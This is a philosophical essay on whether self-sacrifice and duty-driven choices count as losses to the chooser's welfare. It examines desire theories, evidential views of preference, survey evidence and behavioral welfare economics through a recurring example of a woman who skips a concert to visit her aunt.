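The father loses welfare because he loses future years. Heathwood then considers a sacrifice with no effect on the future. Alice badly wants to go to a disco with her friends on Friday night, but she volunteers at a soup kitchen because she thinks it right. She could leave at any time but stays all evening. The argument against Heathwood is that she must therefore want, at every moment, to be at the soup kitchen more than at the disco. If so, she gets more desire satisfaction from staying, and desire satisfactionism implies that she has sacrificed nothing.

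Heathwood replies that this measures her evening at the disco by the desires she has at the soup kitchen, when it should use the ones she would have had at the disco. Suppose that at the soup kitchen she wants to be there with intensity 8 and wants to be at the disco with intensity 6. Her balance is 8 − 6 = +2, and the same desires would give the disco a balance of 6 − 8 = −2. But if she had gone, she would have wanted to dance to the song that was playing and to talk to the person in front of her. Her desire to be at the disco might have risen to 10 and her desire to be at the soup kitchen fallen to 3, for a balance of 10 − 3 = +7. She would have had a better evening by the theory's own measure, so staying at the soup kitchen was a sacrifice after all.

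The opponent can stipulate that going to the disco would not have changed Alice's desires. Heathwood thinks this spoils the example, because Alice would then have spent the night at the disco wishing fairly strongly that she were at the soup kitchen, without forming much desire for anything around her. It is no longer obvious that she would have been better off at the disco. He adds that we can admire what she did without regarding it as a sacrifice.

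Whether this answer works depends on what it means for Alice to wish that she were at the soup kitchen. If she would have longed to be there and found the music hollow, Heathwood is right. But the wish might show only in what she would choose. She could dance happily all night and still be willing to accept a lift to the soup kitchen because she thinks she ought to go. If we measure the strength of desires by such choices, her desire for the soup kitchen remains stronger throughout, and the theory wrongly implies that a happy night at the disco would have been worse for her.

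Heathwood (2019) later took a similar case more seriously in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* You and a friend both crave the last slice of pizza. You tell a white lie about being full and let your friend have it. You crave it all evening but still prefer that your friend had it, because you think that was the selfless thing to do. You lose no future years or later pleasures. Heathwood agrees that you acted against your own interest, and that adding up future desires does not explain why.

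### Finding something appealing and merely choosing it

His solution starts from the word "want", which is ambiguous in much the same way as "prefer". Justin Gosling described the ambiguity in 1969 with an example like Mira's. In it, he is longing for a walk in the country after a morning's work when a note arrives from a deeply depressed acquaintance who relies on his company. He goes, "with a sinking heart", and says afterwards that he didn't want to go at all. A listener might object that he was free to take his walk, so he must have wanted the visit more.

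Heathwood calls the listener's sense *behavioural desire*. To want something in this sense is to be disposed to try to get it, and what a person would choose determines how strongly she wants it. Gosling was using "want" to mean *genuine attraction*. A person wants something in this sense if it appeals to her and she views it with some enthusiasm, and the more it appeals to her, the stronger her desire. She can freely do things that she does not want to do at all in this second sense.

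Heathwood proposes that only genuine attraction matters for welfare. If you let your friend have the last slice of pizza when only eating it yourself appealed to you, you frustrated a real desire and gained nothing in return. He grants that actual cases are usually mixed. A friend's enjoyment may have some appeal, and someone with strong principles may be repelled by the thought of having taken the slice. These attitudes count and can make giving it away better for the giver. The proposal resembles Sen's distinction between sympathy and commitment in that concern for others contributes to a person's welfare when their good appeals to her, but not when it only directs her choice.

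The proposal also solves problems unrelated to morality. Parfit objected to adding up desires with a case in which he gives someone an addictive drug and a lifetime's supply. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful, but the addict wakes every morning with a strong desire for one and satisfies it at once. If every satisfied desire adds to welfare, Parfit has made him much better off. Heathwood replies that the addict gains nothing if the injections have no appeal for him. Likewise, a smoker who spends a month resisting cigarettes gets what he chooses every day, but he is right to call it a bad month.

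One of Mariqueo-Russell's several doubts about the distinction is that the same desire can lose its appeal and later regain it, which suggests a single state with two aspects instead of two kinds of desire. This isn't a serious problem for Heathwood, who allows that desire may be a single state that varies in both its influence on the will and its appeal. He could then say that only its appeal matters for welfare.

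People who feel little enthusiasm for anything are a harder case. Depression or exhaustion can leave someone still pursuing her aims, but without excitement. It seems wrong to say that achieving them does nothing for her. Heathwood accepts a similar conclusion about an imaginary being that plays chess to win but does not mind losing. He compares it to the chess computer Deep Blue and argues that nothing benefits such a being. That is easier to believe of a being that never cared about anything than of a tired woman who finishes the book she has worked on for ten years.

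Mariqueo-Russell also objects that some people sacrifice themselves eagerly. A parent may be enthusiastic about saving her children from terrible harm. But Heathwood can combine his two proposals, adding up only genuine attractions over each possible life. A parent who dies for her children gets something that appeals to her greatly but loses decades of other things that would have appealed to her, so the combined theory can still count her death as a sacrifice. The objection is stronger if she gladly gives up only one evening. The combined theory may then imply that she has lost nothing, but that may well be true.

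### Desires that move us too much

A defender can also reject premise 1 and deny that people always do what they most want, instead of excluding some desires. One way is to hold that moral beliefs can motivate people without a desire. Alice might be at the soup kitchen only because she believes she should be, and not want to be there at all. Sen would then be right that people sometimes choose against their preferences. But followers of David Hume hold that every voluntary action requires a desire, and Heathwood does not want the theory of welfare to depend on their being wrong. The proposal also does not account for sacrifices that people make out of love. Overvold's father wants his sons to go to college, and does not seem to be acting on a moral belief.

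Mariqueo-Russell's own solution, in *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being* (2023), is to accept that desires always move us but deny that they do so in proportion to their strength. His example is someone who spends a sunny day handing out leaflets about air pollution when she could be lying in the park. The work is important but dull, and while doing it she feels that she is frustrating stronger desires than she is satisfying. Suppose her desire to hand out leaflets has strength 5 and her desire to lie in the sun has strength 8, but the first moves her more. Her balance for the day is 5 − 8 = −3, whereas the park would have given her 8 − 5 = +3. She is worse off during the day itself, so the explanation does not depend on any future loss.

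There is independent evidence that people's motivation doesn't always match their desires. Mariqueo-Russell cites the testimony of a severely depressed man who had electroshock therapy, though he had always hated the idea, so that he could attend his son's wedding. On the day, he could not get out of bed, and it broke his heart. It would be perverse to conclude that he didn't much want to go. A person may also forget that she wants to pay off her credit card, or shout at another driver because of a desire that vanishes a minute later. Only someone who thinks desire is just motivation has to reject this account, and that view is implausible anyway, since we often want things we have no idea how to get.

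It is difficult to say what makes a desire strong, if not its power to move us. In the leafleting case, we know that the desire for the park is stronger because of how the day feels to her. That comes close to Heathwood's idea of appeal, although on Mariqueo-Russell's account the desire to hand out leaflets still contributes something to her welfare. The account also gives the leafleter the same psychology as a smoker who breaks his resolution, because each acts on a weaker desire that has too much influence. We can distinguish them only by adding that she does what she thinks right and he does not.

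### Whether virtue benefits the virtuous

All these replies assume that people like the father and Alice lose by what they do. Philosophers in a different tradition deny this because they think being good is part of living well. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship and knowledge, benefit people whether or not they want them, and some of these theorists include virtue. If virtue does benefit people, a moral saint who gives up comfort for others also gains something that a selfish person lacks.

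Aristotle, the most influential source, used the word *eudaimonia* for a good human life, which he thought consisted mainly in contemplation and secondarily in exercising the ethical and political virtues. He thought it also required good fortune, including family, friends and freedom from catastrophe, so virtue does not guarantee it. Priam, the virtuous king who loses his sons and his city in the Trojan War, does not have such a life. Mariqueo-Russell suspects that Aristotle uses one word for two things, being a good person and having a life that is good for oneself, and that these can conflict.

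According to *Altruism Versus Self-Interest*, moral philosophers from Kant onwards have typically treated concern for one's own interests as unrelated to morality. Finlay (2007), in *Too Much Morality*, goes further and argues that what we morally ought to do almost always conflicts with what we ought to do out of self-interest. This is compatible with the view that self-interest includes virtue, since the agent could still get some compensation when the two conflict. But a theorist who holds that view has to say how much, and objective-list theories provide no obvious way to weigh their goods against one another. For a desire theorist, the intensity of the agent's desires determines how much each good counts.

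The result depends on how much weight virtue gets. If virtue is one benefit among many, the father gains the goodness of one generous act and loses thirty years of friendship, knowledge and further generosity, so he still seems to have sacrificed himself. If virtue outweighs every other good, nobody can be worse off for doing the right thing, and self-sacrifice for a moral cause becomes impossible again. This preserves the link between right action and welfare but brings back Overvold's original objection. The reply is most plausible when the person loses little, or when she values her own kindness and is engaged in what she does. Some objective-list theorists make the right attitude towards virtue part of the good itself, so that virtue benefits only people who have that attitude.

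### Mira's evening under each theory

Mira knew how good the concert would be and freely chose to visit her aunt, so life preferentism implies that the visit was best for her. If only desires about herself count, the result depends on what she wanted. If she wanted her aunt to have company, that desire is not about Mira, so it doesn't count and the concert was better for her. If she wanted to do her own duty by her aunt, that desire does count, and since it was strong enough to keep her from the concert, the visit was best for her. It would be odd if her welfare depended on which desire she had, when she herself might not be able to tell.

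To apply Heathwood's summing theory, we have to imagine her at the concert. She would have been absorbed in the music and occasionally thought that she should have gone to her aunt's. If that thought counts as a weak desire, the concert was better for her. If we measure the desire by what she would have chosen, it may count as a strong one, and then the visit was better. Restricting the theory to genuine attraction removes the uncertainty. The concert appealed to her far more than the visit did, so she lost by staying away, though any appeal her aunt's comfort had reduces that loss. On Mariqueo-Russell's account, she also lost by staying away if her desire to visit was the weaker one and moved her out of proportion to its strength. For an objective-list theorist, she gave up some pleasure to do something kind, and whether she lost overall depends on how much each contributes to her welfare.

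Desire theorists can therefore agree that Mira sacrificed something, but only by giving up the ability to measure welfare through choices, which made their theory useful to economists. Heathwood observes that economists have favoured behavioural desire partly because they can measure it this way, and that ease of measurement is not evidence that a theory of welfare is true.

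## When a choice is good evidence of the chooser's welfare

Economists can treat choices as evidence of welfare without defining welfare by choice. Hausman and McPherson defend welfare economics in this way. They accept that welfare is not preference satisfaction, but argue that economists don't need a philosophical theory of what welfare is. When people are pursuing their own interests and judge them reasonably well, economists can learn what is good for them from what they prefer.

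The view that preferences are only evidence of welfare is compatible with several theories of what welfare is. A person may be good at choosing what benefits her whether her welfare consists in pleasure, in friendship and knowledge, or in getting what appeals to her. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* argues for the rival view that satisfying an informed preference constitutes welfare. Anyone who treats preferences only as evidence has to say when they are good evidence.

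### Information, judgement and self-interest

Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, finds three conditions in Hausman's *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare*. A choice is evidence of the chooser's welfare if:

1. she has true beliefs about which options are open to her,
2. she is a competent judge of what will promote her welfare, and
3. her choice aims at promoting her own welfare.

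Someone buying a toaster usually meets all three conditions. She can see the models and their prices on the shelf, she knows from years of eating toast how she likes it, and she wants the toaster for her own breakfast. If she pays extra for the four-slot model, it will probably suit her better than the two-slot one. The inference can still fail if she overestimates how often she will have guests, or if she avoids the two-slot model because its manufacturer mistreats its workers.

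A nurse's choice to leave a hospital ward for a career in hospice care may be poor evidence of her welfare for three reasons. She may not know that the hospital would have let her work part-time. Even if she knows the pay and the hours, she may find it hard to judge how ten years of caring for dying patients will affect her. And she may take the job because dying people need good nurses and few nurses want the work. Better information could correct the first problem, and a trial month might help with the second. Neither would remove the third, because she could know exactly how tired and sad the work will make her and still think she should do it. She may turn out to love the job, but her choice alone is weak evidence that she will.

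Hersch uses a glass of arsenic to show how each condition can fail separately. A person might drink it without knowing that it contains arsenic. An emotionally frail person might drink it knowing that it will kill her, but wrongly believing that death would be good for her. A third person might know that it will kill her and that dying is bad for her, but drink it anyway because only her death will convince the authorities that there is arsenic in the water supply of millions of people.

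Weakness of will is harder to classify. If a smoker knows he would be better off quitting, his choice to smoke is poor evidence of his welfare. Hersch holds that such a choice does not aim at the smoker's own welfare, whereas Fanciullo treats this kind of irrationality as a failure of judgement.

Self-interest is the most important condition for people who act from commitment, and an economist cannot tell from a total ranking alone whether they meet it.

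### Whether self-interested choices are reliable enough

Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues that this defence of welfare economics is incomplete. Its supporters still need to show that self-interested preferences are sufficiently reliable evidence of welfare, or at least that they are in some sense the best evidence we have. These standards differ because the best evidence we have may still not be reliable enough.

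An economist could try to test how reliably self-interested choices indicate welfare by comparing them with how well people's lives went afterwards. She would need a measure of welfare that did not depend on choice, such as people's ratings of their satisfaction with life. But if she trusts those ratings enough to test choices against them, it is unclear why she shouldn't use them to measure welfare directly. If she doesn't trust them, she can't tell from a mismatch whether the choice or the rating was wrong.

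Hersch compares choices with other measures of welfare that governments can use, including surveys of life satisfaction, diaries in which people record how they felt during each part of the previous day, and statistics on life expectancy, literacy and similar matters. Like choices, each of these is evidence of welfare in suitable circumstances. If all the measures support the same policy, a government can use any of them. If they conflict, Hersch argues, the evidential view often gives no reason to follow people's choices rather than another measure. Suppose that people keep moving to larger houses far from their work, but are less satisfied with their lives after the move. Their choices support building more large houses, while their life-satisfaction ratings support building flats near offices.

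The objection is much stronger for buying a house than for buying a toaster. Surveys of life satisfaction can't detect the effect of a toaster, and the shopper knows more about her kitchen and her breakfasts than any official does, so her choice may well be the best evidence. That argument depends on the decision being small and on her experience with similar ones, so it doesn't apply to a nurse choosing a career for the first time.

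### Finding out what a choice was for

Even if self-interested choices are reliable evidence of welfare, an economist has to know which choices are self-interested, and may reason in a circle when deciding. Suppose an economist wants to find out whether the concert or the visit is better for Mira, but already thinks that music is obviously better for anyone than an evening in a sickroom. When she visits her aunt, he concludes that she must be acting from duty and disregards her choice. If she had gone to the concert, he would have called her choice self-interested and taken it as confirmation of his view, so neither choice could have corrected him.

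The analyst mistakenly infers Mira's aim from his own opinion of what would benefit her. In principle he could learn her aim without knowing which evening is better for her, just as we can know that a man bought a lottery ticket to get rich without knowing whether money would do him any good. But he still has to make some assumptions about welfare. If Mira says that she went "to relax" or "because she needed me", he needs some idea of what benefits her before he can call the first reason self-interested and the second not.

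Hausman accepts that economists must begin with some notion of what is good for people. He thinks they can get it from platitudes that don't depend on any philosophical theory, such as that enjoyment makes a person's life better and illness makes it worse. Hersch suggests treating a platitude as a claim that people commonly agree on, other things being equal, so one could in principle identify platitudes by asking enough people. It may be a platitude that a weekend of recreation is better for someone than a weekend of work, even if Casey would do better to put off his rock climbing this weekend because he would earn an extra million dollars by working.

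Hersch argues that economists still need to study choices because platitudes about welfare cover only the easy cases. In those cases, economists can check whether people are well informed, competent and self-interested. If they are, economists can rely on their choices in similar cases where no platitude applies, such as the choice between cotton and polyester school uniforms. This reasoning isn't circular, because economists use rough knowledge of welfare to gain more detailed knowledge, not to confirm what they already know.

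The method is less helpful with Mira. Enjoyment and close family ties both make a life better, but the analyst cannot use platitudes to determine which matters more to her on a given Friday. He also cannot assume that her choice resembles the easy cases, because her motive may be different, and he is still trying to discover it. He needs evidence of her motive that does not depend on his own opinion of concerts.

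The subject of a choice is some evidence of whether people are choosing for their own benefit. Few people have moral duties about how many slots their toaster should have, and an economist can know this without knowing how many slots would be best for anyone. People act for others much more often when they care for relatives, choose careers, give money away or vote. But the subject only makes a motive more or less probable. A shopper might choose a toaster because she is boycotting another manufacturer, and a nurse might move to a hospice because the shifts are quieter.

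The analyst could also ask Mira why she went. If she says she thought she ought to, that is direct evidence of commitment, though people do not always describe their motives accurately. A volunteer may say he does it for fun because he does not want to sound pious, and a man who loves his job may call his long hours a sacrifice for his family. Fanciullo adds that people are often mistaken about their own mental states, especially their emotions. He also suggests that choosing out of self-interest means choosing by what genuinely appeals to you. If so, the analyst can ask Mira what appealed to her rather than about her welfare, and she may find that question easier.

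Regret can reveal that a person was misinformed or had misjudged what would suit her. If the shopper wishes a week later that she had bought the other toaster, her purchase was probably poor evidence of what was good for her. But people also regret acting wrongly, as Mira does when she misses a visit, even if she enjoyed her evening. Her lack of regret about Friday's visit shows that she stands by her decision, which she can do even if she gained nothing from it.

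Finally, the analyst could consult a friend who cares about Mira. The analyst would have to ask what she should do for her own sake, because a friend who shares her sense of duty might otherwise recommend the visit on moral grounds. Unlike her own decision, the answer would then separate her welfare from her duty. The friend may also know things that the analyst doesn't, such as that Mira usually comes home from her aunt's in good spirits. His advice still depends on beliefs about what makes a life go well, but he knows Mira and can contradict the analyst.

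### What people would choose and what they expect to make them happier

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, studied whether people would choose the option they expect to make them happiest. They surveyed 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative sample of 1,000 American adults, and 633 Cornell University students. Respondents considered hypothetical choices between two options, such as a job that pays $80,000 and allows seven and a half hours of sleep and one that pays $140,000 and allows six. For each pair, most respondents said which option they would choose and which they thought would bring them more happiness or satisfaction with life.

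On average, the two answers agreed 83 percent of the time, but agreement depended heavily on the choice. Two of the scenarios resemble Mira's Friday. In one, Benjamin and colleagues asked students to imagine having promised to attend a close friend's 21st birthday dinner, then winning front-row seats to see their favourite musician on the same night. In the other, patients imagined driving to a concert and being the only witness when a truck damages a parked car and leaves. Calling the police and waiting to testify would take about half an hour and might make them miss the whole concert. The table compares these two scenarios with a choice of internships and a choice of free snacks.

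| Option A or option B | Choice and expected happiness agree | Choose A, but expect B to make them happier | Choose B, but expect A to make them happier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday dinner or concert (students) | 78% | 15% | 7% |
| Reporting the accident or concert (patients) | 81% | 7% | 12% |
| Boring internship that helps a career or interesting one that doesn't (students) | 62% | 35% | 3% |
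| Apple or orange (students) | 95% | 2% | 3% |

The students' percentages leave out those who expected to be equally happy either way.

To find out what else influenced the choices, Benjamin and colleagues also asked the students which option would be better in 11 other respects, including health, social life and physical comfort. They then estimated how strongly each of these, and the student's own happiness, predicted choice when the rest stayed the same. Own happiness was by far the strongest predictor. Each extra point in favour of an option on the seven-point happiness scale went with a shift of 0.46 points towards that option on the six-point choice scale. Next came a sense of purpose (0.12), control over one's life and the happiness of one's family (0.08 each), and social status (0.06). These figures are comparable only if people use the scales in the same way for purpose as for happiness.

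On average, expected happiness alone accounted for 38 percent of the variation in choices, and adding the other 11 aspects raised this to 41 percent. Expected happiness alone accounted for 56 percent in the choice between the apple and the orange, but only 24 percent in the choice between the internships, where the other aspects raised the figure to 37 percent. Benjamin and colleagues therefore advise particular caution about assuming that people maximize expected happiness in decisions that are important to them.

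Only 7 percent of students called their mismatched answers mistakes, and 23 percent thought they would regret them. But asking the same people both questions may have exaggerated the mismatch, because people who answer two similar questions may look for a difference between them. The average gap between the percentage choosing an option and the percentage expecting it to make them happier was 10.8 points when the same people answered both questions and 7.4 points when separate groups answered them.

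The high rate of agreement between what people would choose and what they expect would make them happier does not answer Sarch's criticism, because an error in their expectations can affect both answers. Someone who overestimates how much a higher salary will please him may say that he would take the better-paid job and mistakenly predict that it would make him happier. To show that choices are reliable evidence of welfare, a study would have to follow people after they had chosen.

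The mismatches show that people are willing to choose an option they expect to make them less happy. The 15 percent of students who would keep their promise, though they expected to be happier at the concert, are in much the same position as Mira. But most mismatches in the survey probably have little to do with commitment. In all seven scenarios where one option offered more money, a larger share of respondents chose that option than expected it to make them happier. Among the Denver patients, for example, 12 percent would take the better-paid job even though they expected to be happier with more sleep, and only 1 percent would do the reverse. Similarly, a student who takes the boring internship is probably looking after her own future.

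People may also care about parts of their own welfare that questions about happiness do not measure. In *Better the devil you know*, Adler, Dolan and colleagues (2021) asked 4,000 people in Britain and the United States to choose between lives that traded happiness against physical health, and found that healthier people were more likely to choose the healthy lives. Someone who gives up happiness for health may be acting entirely in her own interest. A sense of purpose and control over one's life might also be good for a person apart from any happiness they bring. Caring about the happiness of one's family is more clearly a concern for others, but the survey does not show whether people care out of sympathy or duty.

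People can also act from commitment when they choose the option they expect to make them happier. In the accident scenario, 72 percent of patients said they would report the accident, and nine in ten of those expected to be happier if they did. Some may have thought that guilt would spoil the concert if they didn't report it. But a person can expect this and still report the accident because it is right.

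A better test would gradually increase how much happiness people must give up to do their duty. Benjamin and colleagues did something similar with income. They asked some patients to imagine being artists who could paint in a style that would bring them fame after death or in one that paid better now, and they repeated the question with three different salaries for the better-paid style. At any one salary, an average of 12 percent would choose one style while expecting the other to make them happier, but 22 percent did so for at least one of the three. A single question therefore misses many of the people who would give up some happiness for something else. A driver who expects to be happier reporting the accident might still report it if the concert were so good that he expected to be happier going, but we can't tell from his answer to the original question whether he would.

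## What behavioral welfare economics corrects and what it leaves in

Economists can infer a ranking from choices only if the choices are consistent, and people's choices often aren't. An employee may put 3 percent of her pay into a pension when that is the default but nothing when the default is zero, even though she can choose either rate in both cases. If we assume that whatever she chooses is better for her, we have to conclude that each rate is better for her than the other.

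The default is an example of a *frame*, a feature of a decision that can change what people choose but that the analyst assumes does not affect how good the outcome is for them. Behavioral welfare economics tries to infer welfare from choices despite such effects. Some economists rely only on comparisons that hold in every frame, while others estimate what people would choose if they made no mistakes. Neither method detects that someone like Mira is choosing from duty.

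### Comparisons that hold in every frame

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose replacing revealed preference with *unambiguous choice*. A person unambiguously chooses x over y if she never chooses y when x is available. If C(X, d) stands for what she chooses from the set of options X in frame d, then:

*x P\* y if y is not in C(X, d) for any frame d and any X that contains both x and y.*

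The definition applies only to choices that the analyst has decided to respect, which Bernheim and Rangel call the welfare-relevant domain.

Suppose Jill orders her office lunch either just after breakfast or just before noon, when she is hungry:

| Available | Order after breakfast | Order when hungry |
|---|---|---|
| Salad, sandwich | Salad | Sandwich |
| Salad, soup | Salad | Salad |
| Sandwich, soup | Sandwich | Sandwich |
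| All three | Salad | Sandwich |

Jill never takes soup when she can have something else, so she is better off with the salad or the sandwich than with soup. The criterion does not rank the salad against the sandwich, because she chooses the salad in one frame and the sandwich in another.

Now suppose the breakfast order form pictured the salad with chicken, although the printed ingredients did not include it, and Jill went by the picture. An analyst who learns this can discard her breakfast orders from menus that included salad. In the remaining orders, she always chooses the sandwich over the salad and the salad over soup, so the analyst has a complete ranking. If Jill had read the form correctly, the analyst would have had no such reason to discard either set of orders, and the comparison would have stayed ambiguous.

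In 2016 Bernheim showed that P\* is the only rule that meets three requirements. The rule must not rank options in a circle, must rank x above y whenever the person never chooses y with x available, and must never imply that she could have improved on a choice the analyst respects. By the second requirement, any acceptable rule includes every ranking in P\*. The third prevents it from adding others, because if it ranked some x above y when P\* did not, there would be a respected choice of y with x available, and the rule would imply that she could have done better.

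The result therefore depends heavily on which choices the analyst discards. It would be circular to identify mistakes as choices that conflict with a person's true preferences and then infer those preferences from her remaining choices. Bernheim avoids this by calling a choice a mistake only if the person misunderstands her options or their consequences, despite having the relevant information, and would choose differently in a setting where she understood them. For example, American visitors to London sometimes step in front of traffic because they look left, although they know that cars come from the right, and we can call this a mistake without a theory of what pedestrians want.

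Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi applied the method to financial education in a study that Bernheim describes. They asked people to value pairs of equivalent investments, such as $10 growing at 6 percent a day for 15 days and a simple promise of $24 in 15 days. If someone who fails a test on compound interest would pay at most $15 for the first and $20 for the second, the analyst trusts only the $20 valuation. That person could lose up to $5 by turning down the first investment at a price just above $15. The lessons greatly improved people's understanding of compound interest but did not reduce their losses overall. People responded indiscriminately to the motivational parts of the lessons.

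### Estimating what a person would choose without mistakes

*Preference purification* is an attempt to work out what someone would choose with full information, attention and self-control. Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018) discuss it as "behavioral revealed preference" in *Behavioral Public Economics*. The analyst models how preferences and biases together produce choices, estimates both from data, and then removes the biases. For example, a gambler may pay less for a bet on heads after a run of heads because he thinks tails is due. The analyst can estimate his beliefs and his attitude to risk, replace the beliefs with the true probability of 50 percent, and calculate what he would then pay.

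Self-control is harder to model. Norma, who appears in many of Bernheim's examples, plans to eat salad for lunch but orders pizza at lunchtime. Suppose salad gives her 4 units of enjoyment at lunch and 8 units of better health later, while pizza gives her 9 units at lunch and nothing later. In a common model, she multiplies all future benefits by a factor β, say 0.5. A week ahead, salad is worth 0.5 × (4 + 8) = 6 to her and pizza 0.5 × 9 = 4.5, so she plans on salad. At lunchtime, salad is worth 4 + 0.5 × 8 = 8 and pizza 9, so she orders pizza. An economist who regards β as a bias sets it to 1 and concludes that salad is better for her, by 12 to 9.

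Another economist could accept all these numbers but argue that Norma is happiest living in the moment and thinks too abstractly when she plans ahead, so pizza is better for her. Bernheim's 2008 lecture, *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, describes six interpretations of this model that imply the same choices but different welfare conclusions. An economist cannot determine which part of the model is the bias from choices alone.

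In 2016, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden made a more basic objection. They argued that purification presumes a rational agent inside each person, with coherent preferences that ordinary psychology distorts, but such an agent may not exist. Bernheim also doubts that people have complete preferences before they choose. He thinks it more likely that they weigh different aspects of their experience only when they have to make a choice or answer a question, and that the weights vary with the circumstances. For example, researchers have found that the weather affects decisions with no immediate consequences. To purify these choices, an economist has to hold that either rain or sunshine distorts people's judgement, and Bernheim and Taubinsky know of no objective reason to pick one over the other.

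A defender of purification can treat "preferences" as shorthand for the judgements people make when they choose, as Bernheim allows. Purification then no longer assumes an inner agent, but it still needs those judgements to be consistent once the analyst has removed the mistakes. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion does not require this consistency, because it can leave a comparison unresolved.

### Why Mira's choice passes

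Mira would visit her aunt whether she decided on Monday or on Friday, and whether her concert ticket was on the kitchen table or in a drawer. She never chooses the concert when she could visit, so the visit is unambiguously chosen over the concert. An analyst who looks for a misunderstanding won't find one, since Mira knows exactly how good the concert will be. Purification doesn't change the result either, because she would still visit her aunt with perfect information, attention and self-control.

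Bernheim infers her welfare from this result by relying on a premise about motives. When we choose, he writes, "we seek to benefit ourselves" by taking the option we judge best for our well-being. On that premise, Mira's visit counts as the better evening for her. This conclusion is no more secure than it was when economists simply equated choice with welfare, but it looks more secure because the analyst has checked her choice for errors.

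Bernheim and Taubinsky's own account of mistakes makes it clear where the check stops. They suppose that a person tries to solve the problem

*max u(g(x)), for x in X,*

where X is the set of actions open to her, g gives the outcome of each action, and u represents her judgement of the outcomes. A critic of her choice can say that she is wrong about X, that she is wrong about g, that she failed to pick the best action by her own standard, or that u is the wrong standard. Bernheim and Taubinsky reject the last of these as a source of mistakes, because they think it only expresses the critic's disagreement with her values.

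In Mira's case, X contains the visit and the concert. She is right about what she can do and what will happen, and she does what she judges best. But we can agree with her values completely, and think that she was right to go, while denying that u measures how well her evening went for her. What u represents depends on whether she was judging her own good or what she ought to do.

Behavioral welfare economists have developed careful ways to check Hersch's first two conditions, true beliefs and competent judgement, but they assume the third, that the person is choosing for her own benefit.

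Correcting for mistakes still makes choices better evidence of welfare. Suppose 100 people with concert tickets spend Friday evening with a relative instead. Of these, 40 forgot the date, 30 prefer their relative's company, and 30 went out of duty. Those who forgot and those who went out of duty would have been better off at the concert, so the visit is the better evening for 30 percent of the group. If the analyst discards the 40 mistakes, it is the better evening for 30 of the remaining 60, or 50 percent. Further checks for mistakes won't raise that figure, because nobody left has made one.

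Bernheim says he is concerned with the challenges that behavioral economics poses to the link between choice and welfare. He notes that philosophers, including Hausman, have disputed the premises behind that link, and he doesn't claim to have answered every objection. He thinks the conventional notion of welfare is good enough for practical purposes if it captures important aspects of well-being and is easy to apply. That is reasonable for pensions and compound interest, where people are mostly looking after themselves, but much less so for a policy on unpaid care, which many people provide out of duty.

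### Concern for others as part of one's own welfare

Bernheim and Taubinsky do consider people with unselfish aims. One of their examples is Norma, a vegan who cooks her vegetables in olive oil although she thinks they taste better in butter. If she used butter, she would forget having done so, attribute the better taste to fresher vegetables, and feel no guilt. Butter would therefore give her the better experience, but Bernheim and Taubinsky maintain that her choice of olive oil is consistent with her preferences and involves no bias.

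They are right that Norma has made no mistake. Whether olive oil is better for her is a separate question. They use the example to argue that welfare can include more than experience. But her choice is also a clear case of commitment, so someone who thinks that moral choices can leave the chooser worse off will see the example as evidence that satisfying a preference does not always benefit a person.

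In an example from Bernheim and Taubinsky, the government taxes Norman $100 to help flood victims. He would gladly give the money, but he never hears about the flood and assumes that the government is wasting his taxes. The policy makes him worse off if welfare depends on how he feels, but better off if it depends on whether he gets what he wants in the real world. Bernheim and Taubinsky prefer to let Norman decide how much his state of mind and the state of the world each count. If he would rather live in a world where the government helps flood victims even when he doesn't know about it, they conclude that the policy improves his well-being.

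The best defence of their position is that Mira, not the economist, should judge what makes her life go well. Bernheim distinguishes *direct judgements*, about things people value for their own sake, from *indirect judgements*, about ways of getting them. Behavioral economists have shown that people often misjudge the means. In Bernheim's view, they have not shown that anyone values the wrong things, and an analyst who thinks someone does merely has a different opinion about what makes a life good. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* similarly treats the satisfaction of behaving honorably or keeping to a moral code as part of well-being, and warns that people may leave this satisfaction out when they report how happy they are. If Mira thinks her life goes better for her because she looks after her aunt, it would be presumptuous to tell her that she is only missing concerts.

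This is a strong argument for respecting what Mira thinks about her own welfare, but we cannot infer what she thinks about it from her choice. She may believe both that she ought to visit and that the concert would be better for her. If so, deferring to her judgement of her own good means accepting that the visit left her worse off than the concert would have. An analyst who insists that she gained is overruling her on the subject on which Bernheim thinks people deserve deference.

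Bernheim's reason for preferring choices to happiness surveys supports this reply. He argues that an analyst should defer to a person's judgement only if the person made it for the same purpose as the analysis. Governments want to know which option would be best for the people it affects, and he thinks people ask which option would be best for them when they choose. Mira instead asked what she ought to do, so by Bernheim's own test the analyst should not defer to her choice.

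Bernheim gives the example of Norma, who says at a party that she would be happier drinking wine but chooses soda because she has to drive home. He concludes that she is using "happier" too narrowly and is better off with soda. That is convincing if she is afraid of being hurt in a crash. If she is thinking only of other people on the road, she makes the same choice, but we need a further argument to show that she benefits from it.

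The 2008 lecture avoids the difficulty in another way, by defining welfare directly in terms of choice instead of well-being. On that definition, Mira's visit raises her welfare whether or not it was good for her. Bernheim suggests three reasons why choices might still guide policy: they may be good proxies for well-being, deferring to them may lead to better government, or choice may deserve respect in itself. Only the first reason makes a person's choice evidence of her well-being, and it is doubtful in Mira's case.

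### Why analysts cannot simply discard committed choices

The formal method allows an analyst to exclude choices that people make from duty. Bernheim and Taubinsky prefer to exclude only identifiable mistakes, but they acknowledge that some economists also refuse to defer to sadistic or immoral choices. An analyst could also exclude choices made from commitment and say openly that they are poor evidence of welfare.

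But there may be no other choices to use instead. When Jill misreads the order form, the analyst can use what she orders after reading it correctly. Bernheim's definition of a mistake guarantees that such a choice exists, at least in principle. Mira, however, chooses the visit in every frame, so excluding those choices leaves none between the two evenings, and the criterion cannot rank the evenings.

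The analyst might look for a situation in which duty does not arise. Mira would happily go to the concert if her cousin sat with her aunt. Mira cares whether her aunt is alone, so the cousin's presence is part of the outcome. Her choices therefore don't conflict, and the visit still ranks above a concert that leaves her aunt alone. If we treated the cousin's presence as a frame instead, the comparison would be ambiguous, because Mira would choose the concert in one frame and the visit in another. Her willingness to go when the cousin is there is good evidence that she would enjoy the concert more. But concluding that she would also have been better off at the concert on the original Friday requires an assumption about welfare that the criterion does not supply.

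### Treating a principle as a bias

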